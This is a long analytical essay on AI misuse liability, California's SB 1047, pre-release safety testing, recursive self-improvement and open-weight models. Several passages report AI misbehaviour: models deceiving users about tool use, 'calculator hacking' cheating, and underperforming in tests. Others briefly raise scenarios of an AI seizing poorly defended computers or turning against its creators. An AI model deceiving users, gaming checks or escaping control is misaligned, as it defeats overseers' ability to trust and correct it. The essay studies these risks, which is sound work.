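Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, made a similar argument about electric motors. He called a motor a technology, which people can apply in many ways, and a blender an application, which somebody builds for a particular need. The same motor can also go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng wrote that if the law made motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful, and people would lose blenders as well as bombs. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor, so he wanted regulators to examine blenders.

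A motor suits this argument because it supplies the same turning force to a blender and a bomb, and the bomb maker must get the explosive and guidance system elsewhere. But a model that explained how to build the guidance system would supply part of what makes the bomb dangerous. Ng's comparison therefore holds for only some harms, and someone has to examine the model to find out which.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, explained why developers can't simply train a model to recognise misuse. Their main example was phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful file or typing a password into a fake website. An attacker might ask a model for an email that mentions an urgent project deadline and tells the recipient to open an attachment. An honest manager might ask for the same email. The malicious part is the attachment,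 which the model never receives, so developers can't make the model refuse to write phishing emails without making it refuse to write emails altogether.

They found the same problem elsewhere. A bioterrorist trying to grow cells would mostly ask ordinary laboratory questions. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of real news stories, then add misleading context. This may even work better than lying, since research they cite found that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

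Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners, for example, can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. But they saw an advantage in closed models, because a host can look back over the hundreds of requests one account has made. After an attack, the host may be able to tell what those requests were for. They wanted anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. They had little evidence of how well monitoring worked in 2024, because companies disclosed little about it.

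The phishing example assumes a model that writes one email. An agent that runs the whole campaign, from choosing the victim to building the fake website, has the context the model lacked. It is reasonable to expect its developer to train it to refuse. A careful attacker can still divide the job among several sessions or models.

### Requests that are dangerous from almost anyone

Narayanan and Kapoor allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included fake sexual images of adults too, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model lacks the information to determine whether the person shown has consented. They still thought it worthwhile for a model to refuse all nude images, because this inconveniences honest users much less than refusing all emails would.

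O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some requests are dangerous in almost any context. For those, he argued, it makes sense to put the safeguard in the model, while for others it belongs in the product or its surroundings. He thought blanket statements ruling out either approach were unhelpful.

A simple calculation separates the two kinds of request. Suppose that a share $q$ of the people who make a certain request intend harm. Let $h$ be the average harm from helping one of them, and $b$ the average benefit from helping an honest user. Refusing everyone is better than helping everyone when

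$$q \times h > (1 - q) \times b$$

If, to use invented numbers, one in 10,000 requests for the deadline email comes from a fraudster, and helping a fraudster costs a victim £500 on average, the expected harm is 5p per request. Saving an honest user a few minutes is worth more than that, so the model should write the email.

Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for detailed help making a pandemic virus intends harm, and the help raises that person's chance of killing ten million people by one in 10,000. The expected harm is $0.001 \times 0.0001 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 1$ death per request. The model should refuse, even though 999 of the 1,000 people asking mean no harm.

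The model has no information about who is asking in either case. O'Keefe's reply succeeds for a small class of requests, where knowing the kind of misuse and its possible severity is enough to justify refusing everyone. This approach doesn't help when an attacker breaks a dangerous request into innocent-looking pieces. Refusals also don't protect an open-weight model for long, because somebody can fine-tune the model to remove them.

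The 999 honest researchers also lose out. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that hosts verify their users and give dangerous material only to approved ones. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, Anthropic did something similar in June 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos 5 only to approved cyber defenders and gave the public Claude Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards. A publisher of weights could check who downloads them, but could not control who gets them from the downloader.

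### What SB 1047 asked developers to rule out

In 2024 California's legislators tried to settle by law how much a developer must foresee. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, roughly ten times as many as any model at the time, or with similar performance. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis from April, gives the original definition of a "hazardous capability". It meant that somebody could use the model to enable one of the following harms, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model:

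- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model that acted on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out the model having such a capability or coming close to having one. It had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. The definition included capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

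The legislators had thus specified the kinds and severity of misuse themselves. Developers had only to judge whether a model could enable one of these disasters, not to foresee every use or identify any criminal. This was still difficult before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22, because developers had to assess a model before training it but could not assess it until it was trained. This overstated the problem, since a developer who could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model with safeguards and test it afterwards, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

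In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted part of the criticism. Its amendments, described in *SB 1047* (2024), removed self-certification before training and replaced "hazardous capability" with the risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". Developers would write a safety plan before training and assess the finished model before using or releasing it.

The committee also changed the bill's test of marginal risk. The original definition covered only harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The committee noticed that this might not cover a robot that stabbed many people, because its creator could have stabbed them just as easily without it. The revised definition excluded only harms from information that people could find elsewhere.

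Fine-tuning by other people was harder to address. The original developer remained responsible for altered versions unless someone retrained the model using at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, nearly a third of the computing that brought a model under the bill. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range of retraining. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee's remedy was to let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027.

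Opponents of California's SB 1047 often described it as requiring perfect foresight. Ng wrote that it was practically impossible for a developer to ensure that nobody would use its model to cause the harms the bill listed. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected that developers would have to sign a statement covering unlimited time and applications. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said coders would have to "predict every possible use of their model", as quoted in Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024).

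Brookings replied that the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which its text distinguished from full or practical certainty. The critics still had a point about fine-tuning, since developers had to consider what strangers might later do to their models. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" in the final version with "reasonable care", an older and better understood legal standard. At Anthropic's request, they also barred the state's attorney general from suing until a critical harm had happened or was imminent.

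These changes moved the developer's duty from vouching for a result towards investigating competently. The late text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required developers to take reasonable care to test both the model and versions derived from it, and to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also excluded harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm, which partly answered Ng's worry about motors.

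Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but not because he thought misuse was unforeseeable. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. It also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles Ng's, but the first conflicts with it, because nobody would know that a small model was dangerous without testing it. Newsom also rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting. A narrower law, SB 53, followed in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the law limits catastrophic risk to a "foreseeable and material risk".

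### How well do tests predict behaviour after release?

A duty to test carefully protects people only if the tests predict how a system will behave in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a gap between models' test results and their behaviour in use. Some tests don't measure the ability they are meant to, and models sometimes perform worse in a test than elsewhere. In one medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

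OpenAI has compared predictions of some of its own models' behavior before release with what happened afterward. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the new replies contained disallowed content or misconduct, such as deceiving the user about having used a tool. After the new model's release, they made the same count in its real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

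The older approach was to test new models on difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation did so 92% of the time. The simulation was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before, partly because many did.

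The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that had appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service, and engineers may be able to reduce those differences.

A host can use this method much more effectively than a publisher of weights, because the host has recent conversations to start from and can compare its predictions with what happens. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but still useful predictions, so a publisher could run a version of the simulation before release. But the publisher would not know how people would fine-tune the model, and it could not see their conversations afterwards.

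The method is also unsuited to detecting very rare misuse. If one conversation in ten million involved serious planning for a biological attack, a random sample of 1.3 million would have only about a 12% chance of containing one. To assess such dangers, developers test whether a model can help with an attack, and the results have changed quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in December 2024 researchers from several universities and companies concluded that current models posed no immediate biological risk. By April 2025 OpenAI thought its models were approaching its "high risk" level, and in May Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. The researchers may have been right about the models they reviewed, but their conclusion was a poor guide to models released months later.

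Test results can also be hard to interpret for a single model. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. One success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may mean only that the testers used the wrong prompt or tools. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. According to *Five Things*, the company judged in June that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping with novel weapons, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for any earlier model.

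Zhang thinks developers could learn more from such tests if they first stated which kind of attacker they had in mind. He describes attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A developer who tests novices over a weekend learns little about what a well-funded group could do in two years. Specifying the attacker would help developers foresee kinds of misuse more precisely, though it could not identify an individual attacker.

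### Buytaert's proposal

If foresight is so patchy, blame might depend instead on who could have prevented the harm. Buytaert (2026) proposed this in *Responsibility follows control*, drawing on his experience with Drupal, an open-source program for building websites. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, because they control the site. The Drupal project is responsible for what it controls, which includes preparing a fix for a security flaw before announcing the flaw.

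Buytaert would divide responsibility for AI in the same way. Model developers would answer for testing and the decision to release, and websites that distribute weights would answer for the integrity of the files and information about where they came from. Companies that build products would answer for what a model can access and which actions need a person's approval. Users would answer for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

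This arrangement fits most of OpenAI's agent incidents, in which the company controlled both the model and its permissions. It also answers Howard and Ng without fully excusing the developer, because a developer who cannot control every use of a model can still decide whether to test it and whether to publish it.

Making whoever controls an AI system responsible for preventing its misuse works less well when a criminal runs a private copy. The developer gave up control at release, the distributor has already delivered the file, and no product builder is involved, so only the criminal has control. Owners of Drupal sites install security updates because they want safe websites, but a criminal has no reason to install an update that restores a model's refusals. Holding the criminal responsible afterwards may deter fraud, but it would help little after a biological attack, when investigators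 may never find the attacker and nobody could pay for the damage.

Buytaert accepts that publishing a model that could make a catastrophe easy to cause might leave nobody able to control it. He would let a government block the release of such a model, but only with clear evidence that the release would add greatly to what people can already do with existing tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he expected that one eventually would be.

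The demand for clear evidence favours release whenever tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic's tests for biological weapons were becoming. If such a release turned out to be a mistake, the publisher would be responsible for the decision under Buytaert's rule, but neither the publisher nor the government could reverse it.

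## Compilers can compile themselves, so is AI that improves AI different?

The tests that a publisher runs before release stay informative only if the product stays the same. A compiler stays the same after release, although it can help build its successor, as when GCC's maintainers use GCC to build each new version. AI companies likewise use their models to help build better ones, and some researchers fear a runaway process in which capability rises faster than people can respond. Compilers have not set off such a process in about 70 years. How reassuring that record is about AI depends on what each version of a tool contributes to the next.

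### How a compiler builds itself

A compiler is a program, so it has source code of its own, often in the same language that it translates. Programmers therefore need an older compiler to build the new one. The manual for GCC recommends building the new version three times, a procedure called bootstrapping:

1. The compiler already on the machine translates the new version's source code. The result, stage 1, follows the new version's translation rules, but its machine code came from the old compiler and may run slowly.
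2. Stage 1 translates the same source code again to produce stage 2, whose machine code also follows the new rules.
3. Stage 2 translates the source code once more to produce stage 3.

The build software then compares stages 2 and 3, which should be identical. To see why, write $C(S)$ for the file that compiler $C$ produces from source code $S$. Stage 2 is $C_1(S)$ and stage 3 is $C_2(S)$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the stage 1 and stage 2 compilers. Both compilers came from $S$, so they follow the same rules and should turn the same input into the same output. If the files differ, stage 2 has probably mistranslated something. Wakely (2015), in *Is configure (with bootstrap) same as configuring in three build directories*, explained to a user on GCC's mailing list that building a third time without making the comparison is redundant. (A match doesn't prove that a compiler is trustworthy, since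 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that one can pass a hidden backdoor to its successors.)

A fourth or any later build would produce the same file again. Stage 2 may run faster than stage 1, but it translates no better, because the translation rules are in $S$, which no build changes. GCC's developers can gain a little more speed by recording which parts of the compiler run most often and using that record in a further build. In experiments with an old version, this made the compiler about 7% faster at compiling C programs.

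A compiler speeds up a programmer's work, but the programmer still has to think of a better translation method and write it into the compiler's source code.

### Proebsting's Law

Many programmers have had such ideas since the 1950s. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting roughly estimated their effect. He assumed that 36 years of research on optimisation, the part of compiling that makes the finished program run faster, had quadrupled programs' speed, which is one doubling every 18 years. People call this Proebsting's Law, a wry counterpart to Moore's Law, under which the number of components on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months.

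Scott tested the estimate in *On Proebsting's Law* (2001) by running standard programs with and without optimisation. With optimisation, programs that mainly handled whole numbers ran 3.3 times as fast, and scientific programs ran 8.1 times as fast. Spread over 45 years of research, these gains come to about 2.8% and 4.9% a year, while hardware was improving by about 60% a year. The true gains may be somewhat larger, because a modern compiler uses some good techniques even with optimisation switched off.

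Progress seems to have slowed since. In *On Proebsting's Law*, the programmer zeux (2022) compared versions of the LLVM compiler from 2010 and 2020 on a graphics library. Code compiled with the newer version typically ran 10–20% faster, but compiling with optimisation took about twice as long. This was an informal test on already highly tuned code, so other programs might have gained more. But it shows that a better compiler can be slower to use, which makes runaway improvement even less likely.

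Proebsting suggested that researchers might do more good by making programmers more productive. Compilers have already made programmers much more productive by saving them from writing machine instructions by hand. People who write compilers benefit too, which creates a real but weak feedback loop.

### When each gain helps to produce the next

AI could be different if the improved system were better at finding the next improvement. A model that was good at AI research might discover a better way to train models. A successor trained that way might be a better researcher and discover something the first model would have missed. Repeatedly rebuilding a compiler doesn't keep improving it because $S$ stays the same, whereas the AI system would help to rewrite $S$.

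Suppose that the first round of improvement adds a gain $g$, and that each later round adds $k$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ rounds the total gain is

$$g + gk + gk^2 + \dots + gk^{n-1} = g\,\frac{1-k^n}{1-k} \qquad (k \neq 1)$$

The total never exceeds $g/(1-k)$ if $k$ is below 1, but grows without limit if $k$ is above 1. The table shows the totals when the first round adds 10 points on some scale of capability.

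| Rounds | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 0.9$ | $k = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 65.1 | 159.4 |
| 50 | 20.0 | 99.5 | 11,639 |

With $k = 0.5$ the process nearly stops after a few rounds. The columns for 0.9 and 1.1 end up very far apart, but after three rounds they differ by only six points. Anyone with imperfect measurements of the first few rounds could easily mistake one for the other.

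Yudkowsky borrowed $k$ from nuclear physics in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In a nuclear reaction, $k$ is the average number of new neutrons each neutron releases. The reaction dies out when $k$ is 0.9994 and grows when $k$ is 1.0006.

The model treats $k$ as fixed, although easy discoveries may run out or one discovery may lead to many others. It also leaves out the resources that research uses. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article on a recent test of agents, names computing power and data from real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks. If a laboratory has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month, an AI system that produces 1,000 ideas instead of 200 helps only if it is also better at choosing which 100 to test.

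The model also counts rounds rather than months. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with an example he called unrealistic. If chip designers were software running on their own chips, and needed what felt to them like 18 months to double the chips' speed, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5. Any number of doublings would take less than 36 months in total, so speed would become infinite within three years unless physical limits prevented it, as Yudkowsky expected they would.

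### Hanson and Yudkowsky on tools that build tools

Yudkowsky himself raised the self-applied compiler as an example of self-improvement that does not run away. An ordinary optimising compiler speeds itself up once and then stops. He also considered a more promising design that searches for improvements until its time runs out, so a faster version finds more of them. If the first round made it 20% faster, the total speedup would rise to 24%, then 24.8%, and level off at 25%. In the model above, $k$ is 0.2.

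He thought that an AI able to redesign its own thinking would behave quite differently. He predicted that its self-improvement would probably either fizzle out or "go FOOM", his term for a leap far beyond everything else in weeks or hours. Steady growth at a pace humans could follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, and he saw no reason to expect that. He pointed out that evolution, which works blindly, had produced human brains without any visible slowdown.

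Hanson doubted that self-improving AI was so different from earlier tools. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse and led a team that built computer tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools could let a small group get far ahead of the world, this team had an excellent chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought the team failed to get ahead because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

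Yudkowsky agreed with Engelbart that cutting and pasting on a screen is far better than retyping a page. But most of the work of writing, he replied, is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which a text editor doesn't do. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold, an expected improvement of 20% would really be 2%. Yudkowsky added that some programmers still preferred Emacs, and he doubted that computer science would be much further behind without the mouse.

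Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s. Yudkowsky answered that only productivity that goes into making better tools counts. To judge how strong a feedback loop is, he proposed imagining a change to the tools and estimating its effect on the rate of progress. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, their chips might take 19 months to double in power instead of 18, because computers weren't what limited the engineers' progress.

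This test is useful, but as Hanson pointed out, Yudkowsky never said how large an effect had to be to count as "tremendous". Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky's equations left out what even simple models of economic growth include. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog that hosted the debate, a reader named Goetz argued that research in a single field gives diminishing returns, so chipmakers must keep spending much more to maintain the same progress. An AI that studied only how to improve itself would face the same problem. Yudkowsky asked what would hold such an AI back apart from diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. Limited computing power is now an obvious candidate, though he had suggested that an AI could seize poorly defended computers on the internet.

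Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's view fully matches what has happened since. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and modern language models have come much closer to that than he expected. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a huge gain to the switch in 2017 and 2018 to the Transformer, the design most language models now use. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a single insight can matter enormously. But people, not AI systems, discovered the Transformer. The models that use it also learn from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's view that AI would need a great deal of accumulated content. Progress has been fast, but it has not happened in weeks or hours.

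### What AI has contributed to AI research

In its May 2025 announcement of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind reported an early case of AI improving its own production. In this system, Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the next round builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a way to make a large calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

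Unlike a compiler, the system had searched for a method that nobody had given it. But the improvement was much like a compiler's, because the new code did the same arithmetic faster. A saving of 1% also adds very little to the next model's ability to find further savings. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar result from January 2026, when an AI system made a routine used in the protein program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human versions. Experts thought its strategy resembled that of the best human programmers but was better executed. By comparison, participants in a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model invented a technique in 2024 that cut training time by 21%.

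AI systems have done worse on open-ended research questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, but the result suggests that AI can take over much of the labour of research before it can supply the main ideas.

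### Speeding up researchers and replacing them

Compilers speed up the people who make compilers without replacing any of their judgement. AI already does more. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported that since August its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work and had played some part in more than 90% of it.

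The work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did a share $s$ of the work instantly, and the rest took as long as before, research would go $1/(1-s)$ times as fast. That is 1.35 times as fast for a share of 26% and 10 times for 90%. Even at 99%, progress would depend on how quickly people could do the last 1%. If AI did everything, only limits other than human time, such as chips and data, would remain. Replacing researchers could therefore speed up research much more than helping them, even with most of their work.

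Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. The record came as use of the company's coding agent increased, but the researchers also had more computing power. OpenAI noted that hard-to-automate tasks could take up a growing share of researchers' work and slow progress.

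METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for a study it published in November 2026. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He reported METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

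By Yudkowsky's test, this is a far stronger loop than the one he imagined at Intel, where a decade's difference in computers would have changed the rate of progress by only a few per cent. But progress can also double for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth on the research group's capabilities index had nearly doubled from April 2024, roughly when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. That change, made by people, may have caused the acceleration. Anthropic removed some of METR's key findings from the published report, so outsiders cannot fully check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes.

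A doubling does not show that $k$ has passed 1 either. Suppose human researchers contribute 10 points of progress in every round, and AI adds $k$ times the previous round's total gain. With $k = 0.5$, the gains are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. AI would double the pace of research, which would then level off. With $k = 0.9$, the pace would rise tenfold before levelling off. The important question is therefore whether $k$ rises as models get better at research.

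### How fast are training methods improving?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods rather than hardware, by how much less computing power developers need to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put many tests on a single scale and estimated that this requirement falls about sixfold each year. At that rate it halves in under five months, whereas compilers took about 18 years to double programs' speed. The two rates measure different things, the computing power needed to train a model and the speed of a finished program, but better methods still matter far more in AI than they have in compiling.

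Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky worked, cites an older estimate of about threefold a year, based on models from 2012 to 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16- to 60-fold a year, but only for catching up to a level that an earlier model has already reached, which may well be easier than reaching it for the first time.

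These figures show how much there was to gain from better methods, and therefore how much an AI that could find such methods might achieve. They don't measure self-improvement, because people found most of those methods. A field can progress quickly for years while its products contribute almost nothing to the next discovery.

### Sutskever's argument against sharing everything

In his January 2016 email, Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open for a reason that depends on self-improvement. He imagined a "hard takeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2024), a jump in capability too fast for others to catch up or respond. He argued that if this happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, "opensourcing everything" would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI.

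The argument depends on all of those conditions. If progress were gradual, other developers and governments could respond to a dangerous system while it was still fairly weak. If safe AI were as easy to build as unsafe AI, careful developers would not be at a competitive disadvantage. Someone without the hardware could not train the system, even with complete instructions.

Supporters of openness can reply that progress has been gradual, as Hibbard expected, though Alexander feared it might not be. The evidence so far favours this reply. AI may have doubled the pace of research at one company, but people still supplied the most important ideas. This is a good reason not to fear that a model released today will set off an explosion, but a weaker reason to promise that every future model will be open, because a process with $k$ just above 1 would also look gradual at first.

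Hanson has a further reply that applies even if AI advances quickly. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that leaks of information and shared standards reduce the gap between the leading competitor and the rest. By that reasoning, publication makes it less likely that one laboratory's AI will dominate everyone else. Publication would not help if the danger came from the AI rather than its owner. Yudkowsky said that his main concern was whether AIs would turn against their creators, and sharing a method that produced such an AI would only let more people make one. Bostrom's objection that a small lead leaves little time for safety work still applies.

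Publishing weights is much less than publishing "everything". A downloaded model is a fixed file, like a downloaded compiler. Running it doesn't change the weights, although someone could use its conversations for further training. An operator needs chips, data and a training method to make the model substantially more capable. An agent running on the model could write the training code and start a training run, but only on computers it could access.

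The people who could use an open-weight model for self-improvement are therefore different from those who might use it for fraud or a biological attack. A fraudster may need only a rented computer, but a frontier self-improvement project needs a large stock of advanced chips, which mostly limits it to big companies and governments. Many of these already have strong models of their own, so a release adds little to what they can do. It adds most for an organisation that has the chips but lacks good researchers. Chip restrictions would hinder such an organisation whether or not anyone published weights.

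This protection weakens as methods improve. If a training run costs $100 million today and the computing required falls sixfold a year, the same capability would cost about $17 million next year and $3 million the year after. At MIRI's rates for catching up, it would cost between $1.7 million and $6 million after one year. These sums would buy today's capability, not the future frontier's, but the falling cost is still dangerous if today's capability is already enough to do harm.

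The distinction between publishing weights and publishing research may weaken too. McCandlish defended the removal of findings from METR's report partly by arguing that they might be "a roadmap for others to go faster". This is close to Sutskever's worry, and it concerns research methods, which a developer can keep secret even when it releases a model. But if the released model were good enough at AI research, an organisation with plenty of chips could use it to rediscover the withheld methods.

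## Can outsiders inspect and repair a released model as they do open-source software?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can study the model as well as run it. The signatories of the July 2026 letter expected this to make AI safer, because outsiders have fixed many bugs in open-source programs. A programmer fixes a bug by finding the line responsible in the source code, rewriting it and sharing the new version. A file of weights has no lines of code to read, so people disagree about whether it counts as source code.

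### Source code or binary?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) matches each level of access to an AI model with a familiar kind of software:

| What outsiders can do | Example model | Comparable software |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Flamingo | A hedge fund's trading algorithms |
| Use it through one application | Midjourney | Google Docs |
| Send it requests from their own programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Squarespace |
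| Fine-tune it on the developer's computers | GPT-4o | Salesforce's development platform |
| Download the weights | Llama 3, Mixtral | Microsoft Word |
| Download weights, data and code, with limits on use | BLOOM | Unreal Engine |
| Download weights, data and code, without limits | GPT-NeoX | Firefox, Linux |

By this reckoning, an open-weight model has more in common with Microsoft Word, which comes without its source code, than with Linux.

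The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the reasoning behind this view in his essay *Software 2.0*, where he wrote that a neural network's source code is mostly the training data plus a rough design for the network, and that training "compiles the dataset into the binary". The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) applied the same idea in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objecting to any definition of open-source AI that lets developers keep their training data secret. He proposed calling models released this way "open weights" instead.

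Training a model is harder to repeat than compiling a program. A compiler turns the same source code into the same file every time, and GCC's developers use this to check their builds. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, even a model's creators have trouble repeating a training run reliably. The Initiative also says that training data is not source code. People wrote the Linux kernel and can read its code, whereas a language model acquires its abilities during training, often in ways nobody can predict or explain.

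A better argument for treating weights as source code is that people can change them. The GNU Project defines source code as the preferred form for making changes, and weights meet that standard fairly well. People can change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples, which they can't do with Word's spelling checker. The developers of Debian, a version of Linux, have debated whether a model without its training data could count as free software. One reader of LWN's *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG* (2025) pointed out that a binary is useful only for running, whereas people can study weights and make new models from them. The reader thought most people would do better to fine-tune an existing model than to rebuild one at great expense, and developers often fine-tune their own models for the same reason.

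Some changes, however, require the training data. A developer may learn that part of the data was fraudulent, or that somebody has withdrawn consent for its use. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) noted in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* that there seems to be no simple way to remove that information without retraining the whole model. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" particular facts, but according to the *International AI Safety Report* these methods often leave some of the information behind and can damage other abilities.

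Rebuilding a model to a new design also requires its training data. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argued that no engineer outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, because Meta had published only the weights. Apple, by contrast, built the core of its Mac operating system from open-source code written by others.

The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI covers both kinds of change, since it requires developers to release more than the weights. Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share, such as medical records, but must describe it well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not.

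RedMonk's *The Narrows Bridge*, by the software analyst Stephen O'Grady, argues for keeping the term "open source" out of AI altogether. O'Grady also thought that even if a large model's developer published all its data, perhaps only two or three organisations could use it to build a replacement. For nearly everyone else, the data would be more useful for understanding the model than for rebuilding it.

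Weights are rather like source code in that outsiders can use them to adjust a model's behaviour, but they are much more like a binary when someone wants to know what caused that behaviour. Outsiders who hope to repair a model often need to find the cause as well as make the change.

### What "many eyes" can see

Linus's law, which Goertzel and Pitt hoped would apply to their own AI project, is about fixing bugs as well as finding them. In the longer version in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Eric Raymond wrote that with enough testers and fellow developers, people will quickly characterise almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. For that to happen, people must notice the fault, work out what is wrong, and know how to fix it.

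Even with open-source software, outsiders don't always inspect the code. The Heartbleed flaw let attackers read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords. It was in the public source code of OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the world's web traffic. Few people examined that code, and the flaw went unreported for about two years, until 2014.

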